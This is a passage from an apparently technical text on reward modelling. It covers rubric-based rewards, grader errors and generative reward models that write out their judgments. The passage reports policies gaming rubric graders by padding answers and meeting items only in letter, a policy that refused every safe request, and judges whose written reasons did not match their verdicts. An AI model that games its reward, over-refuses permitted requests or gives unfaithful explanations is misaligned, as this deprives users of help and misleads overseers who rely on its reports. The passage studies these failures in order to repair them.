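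The table shows where each response gained and lost points, as well as two weaknesses in the rubric. Response C never answers the question, yet it receives more than half of the available reward, and the dangerous recommendation in response B lowers its reward by only 0.08. A developer who notices this can change the weights before training.

### Rules at DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI

Researchers trained chatbots on written criteria before the word "rubric" became common. Glaese, McAleese and colleagues at DeepMind trained a chatbot called Sparrow to follow 23 rules, such as not offering financial advice and not claiming to have feelings (*Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements*, 2022). Raters tried to make Sparrow break a particular rule, then recorded whether it had. The team used these labels to train a reward model that estimates the probability that Sparrow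 broke a given rule in a given dialogue. Sparrow's training reward added together the average rule score, an ordinary preference score, and small automatic checks for validity and conciseness.

Raters who set out to make Sparrow break a rule succeeded in 8 percent of conversations. Training did not help with several rules, including those against stereotypes, insults and medical advice. The team had collected less data on these rules to protect the raters' well-being.

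In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic (2022) argued for written principles on the grounds of transparency. RLHF typically uses tens of thousands of preference labels, which companies often keep private. They argued that even publishing the labels would not reveal much about the training objective, since nobody can feasibly understand or summarize the combined effect of so many. They replaced the human labels on harmfulness with about ten principles. But the score itself was still not readable, because a language model used the principles to choose between pairs of responses, and its choices trained a preference model that gives a single number.

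*Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (Mu, Helyar and colleagues, 2024) describes an accident at OpenAI that illustrates the problem with labels. The team added human safety labels to a reward model's training data, then used that reward model to train a policy. The policy refused every safe request in their evaluation set. They traced the failure to the mix of examples, in which too few comparisons on safe prompts included a low-rated refusal. The safety labels made up only 1 percent of the reward model's data, and the team discovered the problem only after training the policy.

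Their alternative, Rule-Based Rewards, grades simple propositions about a response, for example that it contains a short apology, refuses the request or uses judgmental language. A grader estimates the probability $\phi_i$ that each proposition is true. The reward adds a weighted sum of these probabilities to the score $R_{\text{rm}}$ of an ordinary reward model trained only on helpfulness:

$$R_{\text{tot}}(x,y) = R_{\text{rm}}(x,y) + \sum_i w_i \, \phi_i(x,y)$$

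The team fitted the weights instead of choosing them by hand. Their written policy determined which of two responses was better. For a request that the model should refuse, for instance, a brief apology and refusal ranks above a judgmental refusal, which ranks above compliance. A language model wrote responses of each kind, and for every pair with a better response $y_a$ and a worse one $y_b$, fitting minimized

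$$\max\big(0,\; 1 + R_{\text{tot}}(x, y_b) - R_{\text{tot}}(x, y_a)\big)$$

This loss reaches zero once the better response scores at least 1 point higher than the worse one. Each type of request has only 18 to 23 inputs to weight, so the fitting takes a couple of minutes on a laptop. Researchers labeled 518 responses by hand to tune the grader's instructions.

Members of the team then compared three policies without knowing which was which.

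| Training reward | Responses without disallowed content | Safe requests not refused |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness reward model only | 93.6% | 98.1% |
| With human safety labels | 100.0% | 84.7% |
| With Rule-Based Rewards | 97.3% | 97.0% |

The rules removed more than half of the unsafe responses but added about one refusal per hundred safe requests. Human labels removed all of the unsafe responses but caused the policy to refuse about 15 percent of safe requests. This test had only 70 prompts that called for a flat refusal. On 790 unsafe prompts from real conversations, an automated check found no disallowed content in 69.3 percent of the first policy's responses, 99.8 percent of the second's and 96.0 percent of the third's.

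The method requires a capable grader. The largest grader judged 94 percent of propositions correctly, and the smallest only 44 percent. Mu and colleagues expected the approach to be harder to apply to subjective tasks, such as writing a good essay. Only part of the reward is interpretable, because the total still includes the helpfulness model's score.

### A separate rubric for every prompt

Developers can often check a model's answers in mathematics and programming automatically, by comparing them with a known solution or running tests, and use the results to train the model. Gunjal and colleagues at the data company Scale AI wanted to extend this kind of training to questions without such a check. They point out that an exact check is equivalent to a rubric with one item.

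GPT-4o wrote the rubrics for about 20,000 medical prompts, and o3-mini wrote them for about 20,000 science prompts. The team gave the model each question with a reference answer and told it to write 7 to 20 items that a grader could check without further information. The model labeled each item as essential, important, optional or a pitfall, and the team converted these labels into weights of 1.0, 0.7, 0.3 and 0.9, respectively.

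The pitfalls show that readable criteria let people find mistakes in a rubric, but someone has to read them. In the medical rubric above, the original pitfall is met when a response *fails* to mention a risk, but in a published science rubric, the pitfall is met when a response *avoids* a false assumption. Both have a weight of −1, which punishes the good response in the science case. The training runs instead treated pitfalls as descriptions of good behavior and gave them a positive weight. This would reward the bad response in the medical case unless the grader guessed what the writer intended.

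Gunjal and colleagues compared two ways of turning rubric items into a reward. In explicit aggregation, the grader judges each item separately and a formula adds up the verdicts. In implicit aggregation, the grader reads the response with the whole rubric and gives a single rating from 1 to 10, deciding for itself how much each item matters. The grader is instructed to return only that number, so there is no record of which items it judged satisfied.

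They trained Qwen2.5-7B, an open-weight model, with GPT-4o-mini as the grader. The training algorithm, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), samples several responses to a prompt (16 in this case) and compares each reward $R_i$ with the group's mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$:

$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{R_i - \mu}{\sigma}$$

Responses with a positive $\hat{A}_i$ become more likely and the rest less likely. The main baseline was a policy trained on ratings from 1 to 10 that the grader gave without a rubric. Implicit aggregation achieved relative gains over this baseline of up to 31 percent on HealthBench, a set of 5,000 health conversations with rubrics by physicians, and of 7 percent on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions. The HealthBench evaluation somewhat favors the method because it also uses rubrics and the team used GPT-4o-mini to grade both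 training and evaluation. GPQA-Diamond has fixed correct answers, so the smaller gain there is more independent evidence.

Another experiment on HealthBench helps separate the effect of the rubric from that of the reference answer. All rubric rewards in the table use implicit aggregation.

| Training reward | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Plain rating | 23.9% |
| Rating that compares the response with a reference answer | 31.7% |
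| Rubric written by a model without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| Rubric written by people | 34.8% |
| Rubric written by a model with a reference answer | 35.9% |

Showing the grader a reference answer raised the score by 7.8 points, and turning that answer into a rubric added another 4.2. Rubrics written without a reference answer did about as well as ratings made with one. The difference was only 0.3 points, though Gunjal and colleagues call it a significant advantage for rubrics. The rubrics also did not have to come from a powerful model. Those that a seven-billion-parameter Qwen model wrote without reference answers led to a score of 31.9 percent.

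Implicit aggregation performed best overall, so a developer who wants the strongest policy has to give up the individual verdicts. Gunjal and colleagues acknowledge that explicit weights are easier to interpret but call them brittle and difficult to tune. When the grader did its own weighing, removing the importance labels raised the score from 37.2 to 38.8 percent. Removing the pitfall items made no difference. The team suggests that models have trouble anticipating the mistakes that matter, and the inconsistent wording may also have contributed. Rubrics written for each prompt did better than a fixed list of four general criteria, such as being concise and containing correct information.

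Rubrics can also supplement exact checks. The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) describes mathematics training in which rubrics penalize faulty reasoning that reaches the correct answer.

Some developers have used rubric rewards in models they released. Moonshot's 2025 report on Kimi K2, an open-weight model, describes a "self-critique rubric reward", in which the model compares its own responses using written rubrics. Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Rubric Anchors*, describe Rubicon-Preview, another open-weight model trained with rubric rewards. OpenAI's experiments with Rule-Based Rewards used a simplified safety policy, so readers cannot tell from them which rules shaped its products.

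### Grader errors and items satisfied only in letter

A policy can exploit a rubric by finding responses that the grader accepts but a careful reader would not. *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* (2025) reports an early case where models sometimes wrote a high-level overview of a response instead of the response itself. It recommends that each item cover a single quality that a grader can check objectively, because wrongly giving credit often harms training more than wrongly withholding it.

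Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, measured how often this happens. They trained policies on medical and science rubrics with either GPT-4o-mini or the stronger GPT-OSS-120B as the grader. Every 25 training steps, they counted how many of the items for which a policy had newly received credit were unanimously rejected by a panel of three leading models.

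| Grader | Medicine: new credits rejected | Science: new credits rejected |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 39%, rising to 65% | 63%, rising to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 15–21%, no upward trend | 19–28%, no upward trend |

With GPT-4o-mini as the grader, most of the medical policy's apparent improvement late in training was not real. HealthBench scores confirmed this, rising until step 200 and then losing a quarter of that gain by step 450. *Rubrics as Rewards* also used GPT-4o-mini as the grader, which probably inflated its absolute scores. GPT-4o-mini graded the comparison policies too, so the effect on the differences between policies is harder to guess.

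Mahmoud and colleagues sorted 53,447 of these errors into three kinds. In 36 percent, the item had several requirements and the grader accepted a response that met only some. In the bicarbonate rubric, for example, the grader would give credit for "150 mEq over the first four hours" to a response that names the dose but not the period. In 35 percent, the grader treated something unstated as if the response had stated it, and in 29 percent it accepted a related idea or merely the right topic. GPT-4o-mini made about seven times as many errors as GPT-OSS-120B, but the three kinds occurred in nearly the same proportions for both graders.

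### Qualities that no item covers

Even a perfect grader can only check what the rubric contains. Mahmoud and colleagues tested this with the medical policy trained under the stronger grader. When the panel of three models judged responses with the rubric, it preferred the trained policy to the original model on 85.8 percent of prompts. Without the rubric, it preferred the original on 78.4 percent. On a seven-point scale, training raised completeness by 1.07 points but lowered factual correctness by 0.85, relevance by 1.10 and conciseness by 2.91.

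A possible reason is that about 90 percent of the rubrics' weight rewarded a response for containing something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a type of formatting. Less than 9 percent depended on whether claims were true or whether the response avoided something undesirable. It's easier to list what a good answer should mention than all the ways it could mislead. During training, the share of items of the first kind that the policy satisfied rose from 27.6 to 42.5 percent, while the share of the second kind fell slightly, from 51.6 to 49.6 percent. Responses also became longer and contained more false claims. This evidence is correlational, and the team trained only one policy in each setting.

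*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* attributes the problem to adding up points, as in response C above, which scored 0.58 without giving a dose. A sum gives an easy item the same credit as a difficult one of equal weight, so a policy can earn its reward from easy items and neglect the decision that matters. In this study, training Qwen3-4B on medical rubrics raised its HealthBench score on prompt-specific criteria from 26.6 to 32.1. Its score on a separate set of physicians' criteria, which assess whether the response handles the situation appropriately, fell from 54.1 to 26.0. In response to "My baby has a fever", the trained policy wrote more than 10,000 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria for that case.

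The same incentive was visible before training. The researchers edited the untrained model's responses to 300 clinical cases and measured how the reward changed. Naming a specific medical item without analyzing it raised the reward by 7.3 points, while deleting the most important advice lowered it by only 0.9. Cutting the trained policy's responses by 42 percent left their appropriateness unchanged, so length was not the main cause of the damage.

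The effect of rubric training on response quality varies by field. When two judge models compared responses without a rubric, both preferred the untrained model in medicine, but they almost always preferred the trained one in creative and other writing. Both also favored the trained model in general dialogue, one of them only narrowly, and they disagreed completely in science.

### Proposed repairs

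Developers can stop training before the damage grows, provided that they can tell when it begins. The training reward is no help, because it keeps rising. Mahmoud and colleagues found a signal that requires no outside grader. They put the rubric $C$ in the policy's instructions, sampled responses $y$ and measured how much less likely the policy was to write the same responses without seeing the rubric:

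$$\Delta = \text{average of } \big[\log \pi(y \mid x) - \log \pi(y \mid x, C)\big] \text{ per token}$$

The gap $\Delta$ approaches zero as the responses the policy writes without the rubric become more like those it would write if shown the rubric. In all four main training runs, $\Delta$ had a correlation of 0.91 to 0.97 with the panel's scores and peaked within 100 steps of their peak. Stopping training when $\Delta$ peaks limits the effects of a weak grader, but it does not add criteria missing from the rubric.

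Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Dropout*, tried to make the rubric a less predictable target by removing a random 30 to 50 percent of its items at each training step. Responses to the same prompt were graded on the same remaining items, so their rewards stayed comparable. A stronger grader not used in training scored the resulting policies up to 3 points higher on difficult HealthBench prompts and up to 7 points higher on ResearchQA, a benchmark of research questions. But the policies still deteriorated. Without dropout, the ResearchQA score of an eight-billion-parameter model trained on science rubrics fell 21.5 points from its peak; with half of the items removed, it fell 16.4 points.

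ProRubric, the repair in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, changes the addition. It sorts the items into two to five groups and gives credit for a group only if the response satisfies everything in it:

$$\tilde{R} = \frac{\sum_k \tilde{w}_k \prod_{i \in I_k} q_i}{\sum_k \tilde{w}_k}, \qquad \tilde{w}_k = \sum_{i \in I_k} |w_i|$$

Here $I_k$ is the set of items in group $k$, and $q_i$ is 1 if the response satisfies a positive item or avoids a mistake. Suppose the dose, the explanation and the dangerous recommendation form one group, with a total weight of 10, and the calculation forms another with a weight of 3. Response A then earns 10/13, or 0.77. Response C drops from 0.58 to 3/13, or 0.23, because its explanation no longer counts without the dose. Sparrow's designers had used a similar idea to choose among finished responses. They multiplied the rule scores, so one clear violation could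 be enough to reject a response, but they averaged the scores in training.

ProRubric also gives each group a condition that cancels the group's credit, such as delaying urgent care. Appropriateness rose from 26.0 under ordinary addition to 36.8, still far below the untrained model's 54.1, and the score on prompt-specific criteria rose from 32.1 to 35.0. The grades are somewhat less readable, because the grader reads a combined description of each group and returns one verdict for the whole group. Letting the grader score the original list as a whole, much like implicit aggregation, recovered nearly 40 percent of the lost appropriateness, about as much as ProRubric did.

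Other projects edit the rubric itself. *RubricArmor* (2026) checks the rubric for defects and repairs them before training, while *MetaRubric* (2026) revises the criteria during training in response to the policy's errors. Because the criteria are sentences, a person could also make or approve such changes. Mu and colleagues found this a practical advantage of rules, because a correction to the grader's instructions applies to all the data at once, whereas a change in labeling policy can mean collecting the labels again.

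### Readable verdicts, unexplained judgments

With explicit aggregation, a person can read the criteria, their weights and the verdict on each item, and recompute the reward by hand. They can also check any verdict against the response, so a careful reader could catch a grader that accepts half of a requirement. These checks don't show why the grader reached its verdict. The judgment that a response "explains why doctors give only part of the total" comes from a language model with billions of parameters, as ArmoRM's attribute scores do. GPT-4o-mini is also a closed model, so outside researchers can't run ablations on it to find out what influenced a verdict.

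Some graders write a short explanation for each item. Mahmoud and colleagues used such explanations to help classify the errors they found, but they did not test whether the stated reasons had produced the verdicts. Training a grader to give better verdicts may not make its explanations more faithful.

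## DeepSeek-GRM: a reward model that writes its judgment

A generative reward model writes its own criteria for each prompt instead of applying criteria written in advance, as a rubric grader does. It then discusses the responses and scores them or names a winner. Because the score is part of the text, the model keeps its next-token prediction layer and needs no reward head. People can read the text before the score, but developers usually train these models by checking only whether the verdict was right.

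### From a written judgment to a number

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling*, introduced DeepSeek-GRM, a generative reward model with 27 billion parameters from the Chinese company DeepSeek. It reads a prompt $x$ and one or more responses $y_1, \dots, y_n$. It first writes a list of principles $p$, then a critique $C$ that applies them, and a program extracts a score for each response from the critique:

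$$p \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_n), \qquad C \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_n, p), \qquad (S_1, \dots, S_n) = \mathrm{extract}(C)$$

The same network $\pi_\theta$ writes both parts, and each score is normally a whole number from 1 to 10. Suppose a user asks how long cooked rice keeps in the fridge. The first response answers two weeks. The second answers three or four days and adds that the rice should cool quickly. An invented judgment in DeepSeek-GRM's format might read:

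> Specific criteria: food safety (50%), practical advice (30%), brevity (20%).
>
> Analysis: Response 1 is brief, but two weeks is long enough for bacteria to reach dangerous levels. Response 2 gives a safe limit and explains how to store the rice.
>
> Scores: 3, 9

The program keeps the 3 and the 9 and ignores the rest. The model writes the totals itself, much as a grader does in implicit aggregation, and no formula applies the percentages. In one judgment that Liu and colleagues published, the model assigned weights to four criteria for computer code but then marked four other qualities, such as relevance and level of detail, before writing an overall score, so a reader can't recompute that score from the weights.

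A model that compares two responses can instead end its judgment with a verdict such as "A" or "B", and developers can use the probability it assigns to that verdict as the score. This score distinguishes a clear win from a narrow one. When Liu and colleagues combined eight verdicts from such a judge, weighting them by their probabilities raised its average accuracy from 67.6 to 68.1 percent.

By 2023, researchers were instructing ordinary language models to act as judges. In 2024, several teams built hybrids, including CLoud (short for "critique out loud"), that write a critique and then pass it to a reward head for a score. Liu and colleagues found that sampling several critiques from CLoud barely improved its accuracy, because the head returned similar scores even when the critiques differed a lot. This is some reason to doubt that the critiques determined the scores.

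### Two stages of training

Liu and colleagues first tested whether principles help. On difficult chat comparisons, GPT-4o scored about 76 percent whether or not it wrote principles first. With only the principles that had led to correct scores, it reached 77.8 percent, and the weaker Gemma-2-27B rose from 59.1 to 68.0 percent. The team used the correct labels to select these principles, so the experiment shows how much good principles can help, but not that a model can find them unaided.

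The training method, Self-Principled Critique Tuning, starts by filtering judgments from an earlier DeepSeek model, which wrote three for each set of responses. The team discarded every judgment that did not give the labeled best response the highest score, and dropped an example as too easy if all three judgments were right. For some judgments, the prompt included the correct answer as a hint. These judgments sometimes left out the analysis, especially on reasoning tasks. The team then trained Gemma-2-27B to imitate 186,000 judgments that passed the filter, along with about a million general examples of following instructions.

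The second stage is reinforcement learning on 237,000 examples, in which the reward model takes the role of the policy. It writes four judgments of each example, and each judgment earns

$$\hat{r} = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if the labeled best response has the highest score, with no tie} \\ -1 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

When there is only one response to judge, the model earns 1 for correctly marking it right or wrong and −1 otherwise. Training uses GRPO, as it did for the rubric policies. If three of four judgments are right, their mean reward is 0.5 and the standard deviation is 0.87, so each correct judgment gets an advantage of 0.58 and the wrong one gets −1.73. GRPO applies a judgment's advantage to every token in it, including the principles and the critique. A sound argument and a false one therefore receive the same credit if both are followed by the right scores.

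The reward also does not depend on the format of the judgment, so Liu and colleagues kept the format intact with a strong penalty for drifting from the starting model. With a weaker penalty, the model tended to collapse on some benchmark categories. The two stages took about 35 hours on 128 A100 chips.

The table shows how the parts of the method contribute to average accuracy on four benchmarks, with one judgment per example.

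| Version of DeepSeek-GRM | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Complete | 69.9% |
| Without reinforcement learning | 68.8% |
| Without the filtered judgments | 68.7% |
| Without either | 66.1% |
| Without principles | 67.5% |

Either stage alone produces most of the improvement. The principles DeepSeek-GRM writes also helped GPT-4o, whose accuracy on the difficult chat comparisons rose from 76.1 to 78.1 percent when it judged by them. They evidently contain useful information about what to look for, but this result doesn't establish that the critique of any particular response explains its score.

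### Sampling several judgments

An ordinary reward model returns the same score every time it reads the same response. A generative one can write a different judgment each time, so developers can spend more computation on a decision by collecting several. DeepSeek-GRM adds up the scores from $k$ judgments:

$$S_i^* = \sum_{j=1}^{k} S_{i,j}$$

The sum can reach $10k$, which allows finer distinctions than a single score. The team shuffles the responses before each judgment so that none benefits from its position.

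Liu and colleagues give an example with two short programs that list a number sequence. The first program adds a stray term to some of the numbers, and the second is correct.

| Judgment | Program 1 | Program 2 | Rating of the judgment |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 8 | 8 | −15.8 |
| Second | 5 | 9 | 1.3 |
| Third | 7 | 10 | 1.7 |
| Sum | 20 | 27 | |

The first judgment attributes a mistake in the same formula to both programs, but the second program doesn't contain that mistake. Anyone who can read code can catch this error in the written judgment, but not from a score of 8 alone.

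The last column comes from a second reward model, called a meta reward model. It takes the prompt, the responses and a finished judgment, and rates how likely the verdict is to be correct. DeepSeek-GRM then adds up only the better-rated half of the judgments. People can read the judgments that are kept, but the meta reward model is an ordinary scalar model, so it outputs its ratings without explanations.

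| Judgments per example | Sum of all scores | Sum of the better-rated half |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 67.9% | |
| 8 | 70.6% | 72.0% |
| 32 | 71.0% | 72.8% |

Liu and colleagues report that 32 filtered judgments score 4.9 points higher than a single judgment generated with some randomness in the choice of words, which scores 67.9 percent. A developer who wants only one judgment can get 69.9 percent by having the model choose the most probable word at every step. Compared with that, 32 judgments add 1.1 points without the filter and 2.9 with it. GPT-4o scored 71.3 percent on the same benchmarks.

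On RewardBench, the 27-billion-parameter model scored 88.5 percent with 32 summed judgments, and a 671-billion-parameter version scored 88.4 percent with one. The smaller model had an advantage in training, because the larger one had no reinforcement learning and learned from fewer judgments.

An ordinary Bradley-Terry reward model that the team trained from the same base model averaged 68.6 percent. It was better than DeepSeek-GRM on questions with checkable answers (66.7 against 59.8 percent with one judgment) but much worse on RMB, a benchmark of helpfulness and harmlessness (57.9 against 69.0 percent). DeepSeek-GRM misjudges checkable questions mostly because it fails to work out the answer. When the team supplied the correct answer, DeepSeek-GRM's accuracy on them rose to 91.6 percent.

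### RM-R1 and Libra-RM

Two later designs put more emphasis on solving the problem before judging the responses. RM-R1 (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) compares two responses and picks the better one. It first classifies the prompt. For a reasoning task, such as mathematics or programming, it writes its own solution and checks both responses against it. For ordinary chat, it writes a weighted rubric, justifies the weights and compares the responses.

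Chen and colleagues first trained RM-R1 to imitate about 8,700 judgments written by stronger models, such as o3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. They had asked these models to explain why the labeled winner of each pair was better, so every judgment argued for a conclusion that the label had already fixed. They then trained RM-R1 with reinforcement learning, giving it a reward of 1 for naming the labeled winner and −1 for naming the other response.

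The best version has 32 billion parameters and averaged 81.5 percent on RewardBench, RM-Bench and RMB. The best scalar model in the comparison, which has 70 billion parameters, averaged 78.8 percent. The best version did especially well on the RM-Bench cases in which the wrong response has the more attractive style, choosing correctly 76.7 percent of the time, compared with 46.6 percent for the leading scalar model of 2024. Those two models differ in size and training, so reasoning may not account for the whole gap. A more controlled experiment used about 9,000 examples to train two copies of one model by imitation. The copy that learned to write out its reasoning averaged 79.2 percent on the three benchmarks, and the copy that learned only the verdicts averaged 76.6 percent.

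Better verdicts do not guarantee correct reasons. In an example from Chen and colleagues, RM-R1 compared two lists of symptoms of sickle-cell disease. It gave accuracy the largest weight and preferred the second list, partly on the grounds that "vision loss", which appeared in the first, is not typical of the disease. But vision loss is a known complication, because sickle-shaped cells can block the blood vessels of the retina. Chen and colleagues count the verdict as correct, so in training this judgment would have earned the full reward despite its doubtful reason.

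Zhou, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Libra*, trained a judge for difficult mathematics at the Chinese company Meituan. They took problems with known answers, collected solutions from several models and marked each solution right or wrong. Libra-RM has to reach the same mark without seeing the known answer. Its first training stage imitates judgments by the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 that reached the right verdict. In the second stage, a judgment of length $L$ earns

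$$r = \mathbb{1}[\text{verdict correct}] - \max\left(0,\; \frac{L - L_{\text{exp}}}{L_{\max} - L_{\text{exp}}}\right)$$

where $L_{\text{exp}}$ is the expected length and $L_{\max}$ the maximum. With limits of 8,000 and 16,000 tokens, for instance, a correct judgment of 12,000 tokens would earn 0.5. This reward adds an incentive to be brief but still takes no account of whether the reasoning is sound.

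The mathematics version of Libra-RM classified 81.7 percent of solutions correctly on a test where guessing would give 50 percent. DeepSeek-R1 scored 78.8 percent, GPT-4.1 69.1 percent and ArmoRM 59.3 percent. Libra-RM accepted 25 percent of the wrong solutions but rejected only 11 percent of the right ones. As with rubrics, giving credit wrongly is the more worrying error in training.

Zhou and colleagues also used the judge to train policies. They had it label solutions written by two smaller models, then trained each model on its own labeled solutions with direct preference optimization (DPO), which learns from preference pairs without a separate reinforcement-learning loop. On the 2025 problems of AIME, an American mathematics competition, one model improved from 39.2 to 43.3 percent and the other from 30.7 to 35.4 percent. AIME has fixed answers, so these gains are real. But the models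 wrote all the solutions before this training, so the experiment does not show how reliable the judge would be with a policy that keeps adapting to it.

### Costs and use in released models

Unlike a scalar reward model, a generative one must write its judgment one token at a time. If each judgment is 500 tokens long and the developer wants eight judgments, the model must generate 4,000 tokens to score a set of responses.

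Liu and colleagues acknowledge that generative reward models are far less efficient than scalar models of the same size, which hinders their use in large-scale reinforcement learning. They point out that a system can write about eight judgments in parallel without much extra delay, although the total computation still grows with each one. Chen and colleagues suggest letting the policy write its next batch of answers while the reward model judges the current batch. If both tasks take equally long, judging adds almost no waiting time. Neither team measured the overhead in an actual training run. Shorter judgments would take less computation, but RM-R1's accuracy rose steadily as Chen and colleagues raised the limit on their length from 512 to 8,192 tokens.

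Some developers have used generative reward models in training despite the extra computation. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes how DeepSeek had the model judge its own answers to open-ended questions, with several votes per decision. Six votes raised its RewardBench score from 87.0 to 89.6 percent. Moonshot's Kimi K2 (2025) also judged its own answers, through its self-critique rubric reward. Liu and colleagues tested DeepSeek-GRM only on benchmarks and left its use in training a policy to future work.

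### Rewarding the verdict or the reasoning

DeepSeek-GRM, RM-R1 and Libra-RM are all trained with a reward that depends on the verdict, and Libra-RM's also includes a deduction for length. This indirectly has some effect on the written analysis, because the verdict comes last and any analysis that helps the network reach the right one becomes more common. But nothing directly requires the verdict to be based on the analysis. A network might choose a response for its length or style, then write a plausible justification, and it would get the same reward as one that had based its choice on the evidence. In *Making Evaluation Explicit Is Not Enough*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) found that training on the verdict alone made verdicts more accurate but judgments on individual criteria less accurate.

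The reward also depends on the accuracy of the labels. In a benchmark example that Liu and colleagues list as a failure, a user complains that a chatbot's cryptocurrency prices are wrong. In one response, the chatbot admits that it has no access to live prices and explains where to find them. In the other, it offers a new table of supposedly current prices. DeepSeek-GRM preferred the first response by 7 to 5, but the label favors the second. If this had been a training example, DeepSeek-GRM would have lost reward for preferring the response that admitted the chatbot's limits. A person reading the written judgment can notice such a case and question the label. They can also see that DeepSeek-GRM credited the second response with accurate prices, though it had no way to check them.

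Lee, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Latent Reasoning Traces for Scalar Reward Models End-to-End*, reward the text for something other than its own verdict. Their design, LatentRM, has two networks. A generator reads the prompt $x$ and the responses and writes a trace $z$, which contains a rubric, an evaluation of each response and a written score. A scalar reward model then reads all of this. Its head computes the actual reward for each response from the internal state just before that response's written score. The two networks learn together to maximize

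$$\mathbb{E}_{z \sim p_\theta(z \mid x)}\big[\log p_\varphi(y \mid x, z)\big]$$

where $y$ is the correct ranking, $\theta$ stands for the generator's parameters and $\varphi$ for the scalar model's. With two responses, $p_\varphi$ is the Bradley-Terry probability. The generator's reward for a trace is thus the logarithm of the probability that the scalar model, having read the trace, gives to the correct ranking.

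If the scalar model puts the better response ahead by 2 points after one trace and by only 0.5 after another, the traces earn rewards of −0.13 and −0.47, so the generator learns to write more like the first. DeepSeek-GRM's rule would reward two correct verdicts equally, whatever their margins. Lee and colleagues also considered a standard technique that needs another network to write traces given the correct ranking. They rejected it partly because that network might produce spurious justifications for any label, which is also a risk with RM-R1's training examples.

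LatentRM uses two networks of four billion parameters each. The table compares its accuracy with that of three alternatives the team trained on the same data.

| Design | RM-Bench | PPE Correctness |
|---|---|---|
| Scalar model without a trace | 75.7% | 65.8% |
| Generative model that writes its scores | 81.3% | 64.0% |
| Trace and scalar head with separate rewards | 81.7% | 71.9% |
| LatentRM | 82.8% | 72.1% |

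Most of the improvement on PPE Correctness, a set of questions with checkable answers, comes from combining a trace with a scalar head. Training the two toward a single goal adds only 1.1 points on RM-Bench and 0.2 on PPE Correctness, and each result comes from a single training run. Lee and colleagues also trained policies on each reward for 100 steps. A judge model preferred LatentRM's policy to the scalar model's in 58.5 percent of comparisons, after a correction for length, but to the generative model's in only 51.5 percent.

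This training makes the trace useful to the scalar model, but the trace may still explain the reward poorly. The scalar model also reads the prompt and the responses, and it may use the trace in ways that a human reader would not. When the generator's written scores ranked the responses wrongly, LatentRM's head often ranked them correctly. Lee and colleagues see this as a strength because it shows that the head doesn't merely copy the written scores. They suggest that the generator's training can favor informative reasoning because it doesn't require the written scores to be correct. However, someone inspecting the model may read text that favors one response while the reward that trains the policy favors the other.

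## Do the written reasons match the real ones? Rationale consistency and RewardExplainer

In the example about cooked rice, the generative reward model preferred "three or four days" to "two weeks" and wrote that two weeks is unsafe. Whether people who compared the answers would give the same reason is a separate question from whether that reason caused the verdict. A model can choose on other grounds and still write a sensible reason. If a model chose an answer for its length and wrote that, the explanation would be faithful, but few people would accept it as a good reason.

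Researchers measure agreement by comparing the model's reasons with those people wrote, but to establish a cause, they have to change something and see whether the verdict or score changes.

### Comparing a model's reasons with people's

In *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), mainly at Alibaba, used a score they call rationale consistency to measure agreement. They started from HelpSteer3, a later Nvidia dataset in which people explained their preferences in writing. GPT-5 split these explanations into single points, keeping concrete criticisms and dropping vague remarks. The resulting test has 1,000 comparisons, each with three to seven points from the human explanations.

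The model under test lists its five most important reasons and then gives its verdict. A second language model scores how fully each reason matches each human point, from 0 to 1. A reason can count toward only one point, so a broad remark cannot earn credit several times. If the best pairing of reasons with points has a total score of $S$, and people made $h$ points, then

$$\text{rationale consistency} = \frac{S}{h}$$

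averaged over all comparisons.

In one case, a user asked for ads for a product called Tips, with a 100-character limit. People preferred the second of two sets of ads. They noted that the first set never named the product, used hashtags and broke the limit, and that the second left out the idea of playing in advance. OpenAI's o3 and o3-mini also chose the second set, but o3's reasons covered three of the four human points and o3-mini's covered none. o3-mini praised the emojis and credited the second set with addressing the limit because the heading mentioned it, without counting any characters.

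The best of the 19 models tested reached a rationale consistency of only about 0.4. The score for o3-mini was almost 50 percent lower than for o3, although the two chose the preferred response about equally often. Wang, Liu and colleagues call this pattern "deceptive alignment", though their experiment found no evidence that o3-mini has the kind of hidden objective Hubinger worried about.

A score of 0.4 also does not mean that 60 percent of the reasons were bad, because raters may leave out good reasons. GPT-5 also kept only criticisms, so a model may get no credit for correctly naming a strength. The comparison between models is more trustworthy. Replacing the matching model barely changed the scores, and the ranking was similar on 207 creative-writing comparisons annotated by other people (a rank correlation of 0.85).

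Another Alibaba team, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), measured how often a correct verdict comes with a flawed critique. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* compares the core arguments of models and people on HelpSteer3. The critique was flawed for 26 percent of Gemini 2.5 Pro's correct verdicts, 34 percent of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's and 44 percent of those from a seven-billion-parameter version of RM-R1. In one example, a judge correctly preferred the first of two answers about the French Revolution, but it praised that answer's structure and called both answers factually correct. The human critique rejected the second answer for its historical errors.

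When the same team checked solutions to mathematics problems, they almost never found a correct answer with invalid reasoning. They attribute the difference to the number of possible outcomes. A wrong argument rarely leads to the right answer in mathematics, but a judge that picks between two responses at random is right half the time.

### Rewarding the reasons as well as the verdict

If a reward for the verdict alone lets bad reasons through, developers can add a reward for the reasons. Wang, Liu and colleagues score the model's ordered list of reasons by average precision, a measure from search engines that gives more credit to matches near the top:

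$$R_{\text{rationale}} = \frac{1}{h} \sum_{k} P_k \, \mathbb{1}[\text{reason } k \text{ matches a human point}]$$

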